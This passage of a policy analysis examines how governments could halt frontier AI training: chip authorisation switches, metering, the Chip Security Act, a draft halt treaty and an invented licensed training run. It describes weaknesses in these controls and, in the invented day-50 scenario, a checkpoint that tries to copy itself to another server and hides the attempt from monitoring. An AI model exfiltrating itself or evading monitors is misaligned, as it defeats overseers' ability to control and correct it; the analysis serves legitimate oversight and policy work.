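Sabotage at the factory is harder to deal with because it could affect every chip in a production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. Ansari also considers sabotage the more serious threat from a hostile state, which could probably break into a few chips in a laboratory but not into thousands. Ansari would accept chips that can be tampered with, provided that breaking them costs companies and criminals more than complying and that a state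 that breaks them leaves traces inspectors can find.

### How long could a model keep running?

Suppose each authorisation lasts 12 hours, and the chips renew it just before it expires. If the regulator decides at a random moment to refuse the next renewal, the model can keep running for six hours on average and 12 at most. How much this delay matters depends on the size of the cluster. The table assumes 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, working at 40 per cent of full speed.

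| Authorisation lasts | Average time left | Longest time left | Most training possible in that time | Share of a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.14% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP | All of it |

If authorisations lasted a month, a developer that had just renewed could finish the entire training run after the regulator refused further authorisation. Petrie suggests monthly renewal only for the backup blocks, which don't use cryptography. The chip would still stop when the authorisations for its daily blocks ran out, unless somebody had defeated those blocks.

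A 12-hour delay in shutting down the chips does little harm if the regulator is worried about what a half-trained model will become. It is far too long if a model is already attacking other computers or if someone is stealing its weights, since a thief with a fast connection could copy the weights of a large model in minutes. Chip authorisation therefore works better against an owner who refuses to comply than in a sudden emergency, when somebody still has to cut the network or the power.

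A power cut would be much more effective on chips like these. Their allowance returns to zero at power-on, so even a brief cut would wipe out whatever was left. The chips could not start again until the authoriser agreed, so the developer's software could not automatically restart the run on them before then.

Shorter authorisations would stop a model sooner but leave the data centre more dependent on its link to the authoriser. Petrie suggests authorisations that last for days, so that engineers have time to repair a broken connection. Shorter authorisations would also require the authoriser to produce more signatures, because every block needs its own at each renewal. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing every 12 hours would take about 230,000 signatures a second, and renewing hourly would take about 2.8 million.

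These times are approximate, because Petrie's allowance counts operations instead of hours. An authorisation sized for 12 hours at full speed would last 30 hours at 40 per cent. An idle chip would keep its allowance as long as it had power, so an owner with a large cluster could run a small model for much longer than 12 hours. An expiry time on each authorisation would fix this, though each block would then need a clock that its owner could not tamper with.

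The authoriser also has to know which chips to refuse. A random number does not identify the machine it came from, so the regulator would need another way to match requests to machines, and a record of which machines were running the model. Otherwise it might have to refuse all of a developer's chips. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or approved jobs, which would bring the switch much closer to what a shutdown order is likely to require.

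### Metering and remote disablement

A meter that counts the chip's operations would suit a training licence better than an off switch does, since the licence depends on the size of the run. According to Ansari, some designs would halt the chip once it reached a set total. Petrie's allowance is already a crude meter, but it loses its count whenever the power goes off, so the authoriser would have to keep the running total. A simple count, like a cloud company's billing records, also cannot distinguish training from inference.

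The H100 already has counters that record its operations, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A stronger design would add a separate processor, in a tamper-proof case, that could check everything going in and out of the chip. Nobody has worked out how much this would slow the chip down.

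Remote disablement is a broader idea, in which the seller of a chip can still slow or stop it from a distance. One version, region locking, would disable a chip whose location could not be verified. In another, which the research organisation RAND calls "offline licensing", a chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired. A 29-day training run would then take about eight years, and a five-second answer would take more than eight minutes. Answers that slow would be useless to most customers but might be fast enough for a dangerous model working on its own.

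Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" if only engineering work remains. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud company cuts off a customer | Currently deployable |
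| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Authorisation using security features already on chips | Near-term, but requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off switches such as Petrie's | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, and speculative politically |
| Joint approval of large training runs by several parties | Speculative |

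Petrie's design has a low rating mainly because it has no prototype. Its random-number generators and signature checks are ordinary components, but the difficulty is getting a leading chip designer to fit thousands of them into a product and prove that they work. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started now, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

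### Keys and faults

Whoever holds the authoriser's secret key controls every chip that depends on it, so the key would be a target for spies and saboteurs. A thief could sign unlimited authorisations, and the off switch would no longer work. If an attacker instead destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would use up their allowance and stop permanently.

Petrie would keep encrypted backups in several places, store the keys in specially protected hardware and require several independent parties to sign together. These protections conflict to some extent, because each extra backup is another copy to steal and adding signatories means more parties could delay a renewal. Petrie's most valuable suggestion seems to be using different keys for different batches of chips. The public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it after a theft, but separate keys would limit the damage to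 one batch.

A fault in the system could also disable hospitals along with AI laboratories. Petrie accepts that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Having thousands of blocks increases this risk, because the chip needs all of them to work. For 99 per cent of chips to have no faulty block, each block could have only about a one-in-a-million chance of failing. This standard is demanding, but a chip already depends on billions of working transistors, and the blocks would add only about half a per cent more. Petrie expects the methods designers use for other circuits to be good enough.

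A failure of the authorisation service would be worse than a few faulty chips, since it could stop every customer within a day or so. Petrie proposes making authorisations last long enough for repairs and planning other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or a hand-carried storage device. This works while the power stays on, but after a blackout every chip would need authorisation at the same time, possibly with the network down too.

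These designs would not affect the ordinary processors that run most hospital record systems, but a hospital that used AI to read scans would lose that service if its chips were shut off. For essential work, it could keep a few chips without the blocks or use chips that slow down instead of stopping. A few dozen chips without the blocks would be of little use for training a frontier model.

Sending data out at every renewal also raises a concern about secrecy. Petrie estimates that the random numbers for one chip take up about 10 kilobytes, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about a gigabyte each time. Some data centres have no outside connection, to protect the weights from theft, and their security staff would want to be sure that the files contained only random numbers.

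### Older chips and reluctant buyers

The millions of AI chips already in use do not have Petrie's blocks, which cannot be added later. A developer could keep training on these chips long after new ones came with an off switch. But their share of the world's AI computing would shrink as the industry grew. If the total doubled every year, the chips in use today would make up about 6 per cent of it after four years, even if none of them broke. A rule could also require an off switch on some existing chips through their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Petrie and colleagues have proposed an off switch of this kind that uses security features already on the chips. It would be quicker to introduce than the blocks but easier for a skilled attacker to break, because all the protection is in one place.

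Opposition from foreign buyers may be the hardest problem. Few governments would want their hospitals, banks and armed forces to depend on chips that Washington could switch off. Ansari calls this objection political and says it has no purely technical answer. This objection helps explain why Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative even though the engineering looks possible. Ansari also cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by pushing the rival country to develop its own chips faster.

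One reply is to share control, so that a chip would stop only if several governments agreed. In Petrie's scheme, chips stop unless a renewal is signed, so if every government had to sign, any one of them could shut down the others' data centres by doing nothing. Requiring only three of five signatures would prevent that, because three governments would have to withhold their signatures to stop a chip. Buyers might also accept the chips in exchange for easier access to the best hardware. That could work while Nvidia and its manufacturers are so far ahead, but it gives China and other countries another reason to catch up.

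### Nvidia's position

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a built-in control would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit, and compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read people's messages. He did not object to software for monitoring or locating chips, as long as the customer chose to use it. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia days earlier over suspected backdoors, so the company also had a commercial reason to take a firm position.

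The comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly fair to Petrie's design, which would give nobody access to a customer's data and, in its main version, would store no secret on the chip. But Reber's underlying objection is that somebody other than the owner could turn the chip off, which is the purpose of chip authorisation. Better engineering would make the switch harder to hijack, but it would not make an owner who distrusts the authoriser any more willing to accept it.

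Nvidia has moved much further on tracking. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence. This tool, which Nvidia introduced as optional in 2025, lets customers prove which chips they have and where they are. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, and the Commerce Department uses its records in audits.

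In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

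### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (2025) is a bill meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The original version would have required exported chips to have location verification within 180 days. It also suggested that better security could justify looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. A similar bargain might persuade buyers to accept an off switch.

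Lawmakers have since made it more flexible. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a new text offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether somebody had illegally diverted the chip. It could be an audit at the customer's site, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or a "ping", in which the chip exchanges signals with a server at a known location. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

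The June text would therefore allow but not require location checks, and it would not require chips to have a shutdown mechanism. It states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to the chip for location checks, which would make it hard to use the text to introduce something like Petrie's blocks.

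The bill says that it does not direct the use of kill switches, but it does not forbid them. Two years after it became law, the Secretary would have to start assessing stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could later make some of them compulsory for exports. A future Secretary might argue that this allows kill switches. A court could well be sceptical, since Congress mentioned them only to say that it was not asking for them.

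For a shutdown duty, the more important limit is that the June text does not direct the Secretary to apply any of its rules to chips inside the United States. Many of the largest training clusters are there, so the bill would not help the government stop a training run in Texas or Tennessee. The programme would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version a House committee approved in March would need ten extra staff and $12 million up to 2031. An agency that had to renew permissions for millions of chips continuously would need far more staff and money.

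The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill was not yet law, and negotiators may have changed the June wording.

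Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. A chip could connect only after the licence had been verified. That would be much closer to chip authorisation than anything in the Chip Security Act. To serve as a shutdown power, the bill would also have to require repeated checks at regular intervals, because a chip checked only once could run indefinitely after the government withdrew the licence.

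## What a halt would require of the whole supply chain

If one cluster is turned off, a developer could resume training from a checkpoint on another company's machines, and its competitors would not have to stop. A general halt would have to cover the world's large data centres, the factories that supply them and the copies of models already in circulation. No government can do this today, although some of the necessary capabilities exist.

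### What six weeks of delay achieves

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

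That is about one day gained for every two to three weeks of waiting. The gain is probably small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so its staff can keep improving their methods and start the postponed run with a better design. The pretraining chips can also do other work in the meantime, and the delay does not apply to other developers. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and could be well off, but even if the true figure were five times as high, it would be only 10 to 15 days.

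OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company also paused its training after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies decided for themselves when to stop. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A report summarised by Fudan University proposes that laboratories in several countries stop together, with outside checks, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

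The United States could order a halt at home with little preparation, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper's simplest option would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Frontier training would stop, but people could keep using existing models and the companies could keep earning money. Auditors inside each company would check what the machines were doing. A cloud provider would struggle to do this from outside because reinforcement learning looks so much like inference. Companies could still weaken the order's effect by generating training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

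### Following chips from the factory

A lasting halt would need a record of where the chips are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system, called a Compute Pause Button, for preventing training runs above a set size. The system includes the customer checks and chip authorisation that other researchers have proposed, and adds a registry of chip production and a "chain of custody", a record of everyone who has held each chip.

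The registry would start with chipmakers, who would register each plant and report how many advanced chips it made, their specifications and who bought them. An international technical body would keep the records and compare them with factory output, customs documents and the purchases of large cloud companies. National export agencies could refuse an export licence if the figures did not match, but the technical body could not block a sale itself.

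Each chip would also get a cryptographic identifier when it was made. A central database would record the chip's owner, location, declared use and every later transfer. Customs officers would check shipments against the database and seize undeclared chips. Certified auditors would visit data centres to check that the chips there matched their entries. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose tracking the machines and materials that chip factories need, such as ASML's lithography systems, so that nobody could secretly build an unregistered factory. They point to an American law under which companies trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold from conflict zones. Chips should be easier to trace than gold, since each can carry its own number and nobody can melt a chip down and sell it as new.

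Very little of this exists. Chipmakers and distributors have sales records, but no international body appears to collect them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers only a small fraction of the chips in use.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grades 35 measures by how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technological hurdles remain, though there may be legal or political ones. The times in the table below come from Al Ramiah and colleagues and from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also written at MIRI.

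| Measure | Who would carry it out | Readiness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace chips already sold | Chipmakers and distributors, for national authorities | High | Days for the largest clusters, up to two years for small ones |
| Inspect data centres | National authorities and foreign inspectors | High | Days at known sites |
| Limit the connections between groups of chips | Data-centre operators | High | Under a year |
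| Move scattered chips into registered data centres | Owners, under official supervision | Medium | Months |
| Build location checks and usage controls into chips | Chip designers and manufacturers | Low | Two to five years to develop, then more time to replace or refit chips |

The quick measures rely on officials who can read sales records, enter buildings and give orders, so they need a law and trained staff in place before a halt begins. They also work best when owners cooperate. Controls that would hold against a determined owner, and particularly against a government, take years to put in place.

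Limits on connections between groups of chips may not stay effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual traffic and achieved comparable results. A developer using that method could spread a training run across groups that the authorities thought they had isolated.

### A treaty with limits on training

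Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They believe that premature development could cause human extinction, and this explains why their limits are so low. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and a joint technical body would run it from day to day. The draft sorts training runs by size:

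- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer would need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to submit its code, data and planned computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The upper limit is a tenth of ControlAI's licensing threshold. It is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, so the treaty would set the industry back as well as halt its progress.

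The middle band works much like a training licence with a shutdown order attached. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during a run and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. The run would resume only when the body thought it was safe. A developer that disagreed would have to persuade its own government to object, because only governments could use the treaty's dispute procedure.

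Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was computing, its operator would have to switch off the AI hardware, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

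Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, using 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed. An unregistered cluster of 16 would reach the upper limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

Training on 16 chips is too slow to be practical, but only if training methods do not improve. If the computation needed for a given model keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equivalent model in about 81 days. The draft would therefore ban research that greatly reduces the computation needed to train general-purpose AI, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The ban on research is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new training method can start as a page of mathematics and would not be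 detected by monitoring electricity use.

### From the first day to the second year

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, because these are both the fastest and the easiest to find.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
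| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need for a forbidden training run, except at the largest sites. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do more than eight times the permitted amount of training on the first day. Inspectors would have to know where these sites are in advance and arrive as the treaty took effect.

Satellites can pick out clusters of 10,000 chips or more from their size, heat and power lines. Some factories use as much electricity as a large data centre, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters to make sure that nobody has secretly converted them. For clusters of around 1,000 chips, investigators would rely more on sales records and interviews with the technicians who build and cool data centres. For smaller clusters, they would need informants, undercover purchases and payments to owners who hand over their chips.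 Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

Smuggled chips are a serious problem for any such count. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. If investigators recovered 99 per cent of the lower figure, 1,000 chips would remain, and anyone who assembled them could finish a forbidden training run in under 12 days. Those chips would draw only about a megawatt, so they could fit in an ordinary industrial building. A recovery rate that an export-control agency might consider excellent could therefore still be too low for this treaty.

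### Facilities in other countries

A national shutdown order usually applies only within the country that issues it. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could monitor a registered data centre in any member country, regardless of who owned or rented the chips. Foreign customers, including those from countries outside the treaty, could keep using those machines for permitted work.

ControlAI's proposed independent regulator would not fit China's institutions, a problem that Scher and colleagues mostly avoid. Their draft has each government create or empower an agency to enforce the research rules, but the agency need not be independent. American and Chinese officials would then check each other's compliance through inspections and their own intelligence services. This arrangement seems more realistic than expecting Beijing to create a regulator that could overrule the Communist Party, and it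 would also suit Americans who distrust their own regulators.

Surprise inspections are the treaty's weak point. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. That might stop somebody removing 1,000 chips, but it would not stop them copying the weights elsewhere. The whole executive council, whose original members are the United States and China, would also have to agree to an inspection first. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own secret data centre. The treaty would work better if inspections went ahead unless both governments objected.

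Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, might be unable to sign an agreement to halt because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States.

Countries that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or destroy its large clusters. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a precedent for such a strict exit rule. A determined government may also care little about the penalties, as North Korea's withdrawal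 from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows.

An American halt would have a limited effect if China did not join it. Scher and colleagues guess that the leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic because it expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too, since they train on the answers of American models and may steal American methods. This effect would weaken as Chinese developers came to rely more on their own research.

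### Copies that nobody can recall

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using these models. Their draft would instead forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP to train any older model further. But by their own figures, 16 H100s could do that much training in about 73 days, and a cluster of that size would not have to register. The rule would stop companies that obey the law, but a small group willing to break it could probably do so unnoticed.

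Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "model locking", in which chips would encrypt the weights during training so that only authorised machines could run the finished model. They cite an estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. Locking would make stolen weights much less useful, but it would not stop the original developer from misusing the model, and it cannot protect weights that are already public.

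The draft treaty also concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is now weaker, because AI does a growing share of the leading developers' research. A halt that left existing models running freely might therefore leave them working on their successors. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, controls must also cover inference, which would be more invasive. A compute provider would then need to be able to stop finished models as well as training runs.

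An appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers what to do if a model is already spreading by itself or attacking other computers. Investigators would first trace it to particular machines, for example through its internet addresses. Cloud companies, payment services and online job platforms would check that their customers were human, to keep the model from renting more computers or earning money. Data-centre operators would then switch off the machines the investigators had found. Stock exchanges and electricity networks would need automatic safeguards to stop failures from spreading.

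A halt might not work if copies of the model were running on large numbers of personal computers. The appendix lists some desperate measures for further research, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and releasing cyber weapons that spread from computer to computer. The MIRI researchers do not know whether any of these would succeed. A blackout would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, and copies elsewhere would keep running. Such measures make sense only if the alternative is a catastrophe, so there is good reason to be able to stop a model before it leaves the data centre.

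### The dangers of strict control

A government that knows where every large group of chips is, and can switch them off, has a great deal of power over its citizens and companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse the powers to centralise computing, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that superintelligence would be worse, because it could give unrivalled power to the one to ten people who controlled it. That answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but much less persuasive to someone who thinks it is decades away, since the surveillance would begin immediately.

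Suggested safeguards include shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Some separation of duties would also help. A registry could record each chip's location and owner without recording what people asked the models running on it, and a court could review any order to cut off a particular customer.

War is probably a greater danger. Under the draft, any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could attack the project if other methods had failed or there was no time to try them. The executive council would review the attack only afterwards, and since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block criticism of itself. Evidence about hidden data centres will often be ambiguous, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could kill far more people than many of the AI accidents that a shutdown duty is meant to prevent.

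Strict controls could also make a later race faster. If factories kept producing chips during a halt, developers would have far more computing power when it ended, and AI might advance in a sudden jump. The MIRI researchers cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. Scher and colleagues would let the executive council limit chip production. This would reduce the problem but give countries outside the treaty even more reason to build their own factories.

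*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also sets out a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen plants can make the most advanced chips, and rival governments could confirm the closures from satellite pictures and electricity use. This plan would involve much less surveillance because inspectors would not need to look inside data centres. But every existing chip would keep running, and hospitals and businesses would have to share a fixed supply of computing power with the developers whose work had prompted the moratorium.

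## How a shutdown duty and a training licence work together

A single government could combine parts of these schemes for training runs inside its borders, without waiting for a treaty. The table compares five proposals with one real intervention, the export-control letters that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026.

| | ControlAI's licences | SB 1047 | British last-resort clause (Commons version) | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Letters to Anthropic |
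|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Vetoed in 2024 | Proposed, not adopted | Pending | Pending | Used, then lifted |
| Who bears the duty | Developer | Developer and cluster operator | Data-centre operator | Companies selling access to the largest models | Developer, and anyone who knowingly takes part | Anthropic |
| What triggers an order | The board's judgement | No official could give one | An AI emergency involving a protected computer system | A covered incident | An imminent catastrophic risk | Officials' concern about foreign access |
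| Is training covered? | Yes | Yes | Only by closing the whole site | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Are drills required? | No | No | Yes | Only if the department's rules add them | No | No |
| Who verifies? | Not stated | An outside auditor, yearly | Not stated | Homeland Security | Not stated | Not stated |
| How to appeal | Not stated | Not applicable | High Court, if officials step in | Secretary within 48 hours, court within 60 days | Hearing, then court after a final order | Not stated |
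| What permits restart | Not stated | Not stated | A review, a report and preventive measures | Not stated | Stated conditions met, no imminent risk, or expiry | Negotiation |

The British clause provides for drills, the Kill Switch Act provides for inspection, and the FRONTIER Act has the most complete rules for restarting. Of the three, only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers individual training runs, but it does not require anyone to prepare for stopping one. A training licence could fill that gap, because the regulator can require a working shutdown plan before it allows the developer to start training.

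### Permission before, a stop afterwards

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the think tank LawAI, classes licensing as a preventive measure. Prevention is most valuable when a harm is fast or hard to reverse, but regulators must predict the harm and may restrict too much. Measures that respond to harm let society learn from experience, but only after some people have been harmed. According to the paper, an effective regime will probably need both. A shutdown duty falls between the two, since an authority uses it after a danger has appeared but ideally before anyone is hurt.

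The same paper argues for strengthening defences, such as cyber security, rather than restricting AI, because restrictions encourage workarounds, require centralised power and can make AI less useful. This is a fair objection to a broad licence but a weaker one to a shutdown duty, which restricts nothing until someone orders a shutdown.

Gregory Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) considers three ways to arrange the licences: a single licence that lasts from before training until after release, separate licences for each stage, and a release licence with conditions that also apply to training. Under separate licences, for example, Microsoft would need one for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith warns that rules limited to release would miss dangers during training, such as a rival country stealing a model from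 a poorly secured cluster. The conditions Smith suggests cover security, testing and monitoring, but a licence could easily require a shutdown plan as well.

Shahar Avin's flowchart *AI Regulation*, known as the Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint, starts with the compute provider, which checks who its customer is and blocks developers on a sanctions list. A developer without permission to train high-risk models has to apply for it, and the state prosecutes unlicensed training of the most dangerous of these models. The chart does not clearly require the provider to check for that permission, but a company that already checks a sanctions list could just as easily check for a licence.

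### An invented training run

The following companies, authorities and events are invented. Alder, a frontier developer, wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It rents 100,000 H100s from a cloud company, Birch, for the main run. A second provider, Cedar, supplies 20,000 more to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning, and also stores copies of the checkpoints. At 40 per cent of full speed, the main run takes Birch's chips 87 days. At $3 per chip-hour, they cost $7.2 million a day, or about $625 million for the run.

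If an authority stopped only Birch, Alder could load a checkpoint at Cedar and continue training at a fifth of the speed. The shutdown plan therefore has to cover both Birch and Cedar.

In its application, Alder lists every site, the machines at each, and the places where it will keep checkpoints. It also names people at all three companies who can stop a job and will answer the phone at any hour. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers, but not their hosts, to register a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact.

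The plan has to be specific enough for an outsider to check. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to state their safety rules objectively enough for a third party to readily tell whether the rules had been followed. A promise to stop training if a checkpoint tries to copy its own weights in two out of ten trials would meet that standard, but a promise to stop "if serious risks emerge" would not.

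Alder also has to argue that the run itself is acceptably safe. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this to the "safety case" for a nuclear power plant, and notes that regulators already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments in advance. Belfield thinks this would add little work for developers, because they assess the risks of such an expensive project anyway. The regulator's burden might be small too, since Belfield expected five to ten companies to do one or two frontier runs each per year, which means at most 20 applications. Cheaper chips will bring more companies over any fixed threshold, but an authority could still examine a few dozen applications properly.

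Before granting the licence, the authority holds a joint test. Alder starts a small job across both providers, and the authority sends a practice shutdown order at an unannounced time. Alder passes only if both sites stop, the outside connections close, and nothing restarts at Cedar from a checkpoint saved at Birch. Two hours of testing on all 120,000 chips costs $720,000, about 0.1 per cent of the main run's cost.

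### From the start of the run to the first report

Neither provider may supply machines for the run until it has seen Alder's licence. A copy from Alder would be easy to forge, so Birch and Cedar look up the licence in the authority's register and check that it covers their sites, the dates and the planned computation.

Birch stands to earn $7.2 million a day, so it needs a good reason to refuse an unlicensed customer. Belfield would have the authorities halt runs that break the rules and punish both the developer and the data centre according to how much each was to blame. A provider that checked the register in good faith should not be punished if the entry later proves wrong.

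The main drawback of this rule is delay. If the licence arrives a week late, Alder may owe about $50 million for chips it cannot use as planned. The authority could let Alder install software and run small jobs in the meantime, and the law could set a deadline for the decision. Automatically approving applications that the authority has not decided by the deadline would protect Alder better, but it would let through the applications that officials found hardest to judge.

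During the run, Alder needs an amendment to its licence before it adds a provider, moves checkpoints to a new site or greatly increases the computation. Otherwise the shutdown plan would soon be out of date. For minor changes, such as replacing broken machines, it only has to update the register.

In Avin's flowchart, the developer first trains a small version of the model, then larger ones, and sends checkpoints to outside evaluators for testing along the way. If the model shows unexpected dangerous behaviour, the developer stops, reports to the regulator and alerts other developers.

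Alder must also report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours for most reports, starting when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. In that time Birch's chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model at ControlAI's licensing threshold. An authority supervising a live run would want a short notice within an hour or so and a full report within the 72 hours. It would then have to pay staff to read notices at night, and many of the notices would be false alarms.

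### The order on day 50

On day 50, an outside evaluator finds that the latest checkpoint tried to copy itself to another server during a routine programming task and hid the attempt from the monitoring software. The emergency authority decides to stop the run.

It sends the same order to Alder, Birch and Cedar at the same time. If it told only Alder, Birch might keep the machines running for hours without knowing anything was wrong. The order identifies the jobs by their register numbers, so neither provider has to guess which machines to stop.

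The time limit depends mostly on how quickly somebody could copy the model. Suppose it has 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes each. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, copying the weights would take

4 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁰ bytes per second) = 320 seconds,

or just over five minutes. The order therefore gives the providers five minutes to cut the outside connections and the link between them, without waiting for Alder. Alder then has 30 minutes to save a final checkpoint and end the jobs. Birch's chips could do only 0.024 per cent of the run in that half hour, so a tidy stop costs very little in safety once the connections are closed.

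If Alder has not confirmed the stop after 30 minutes, both providers end its jobs. If a provider does not act, the owner of its building cuts the power to the halls listed in the plan. If that also fails, officials go to the site with their own engineer. Each company knows when it must act, which SB 1047 did not specify.

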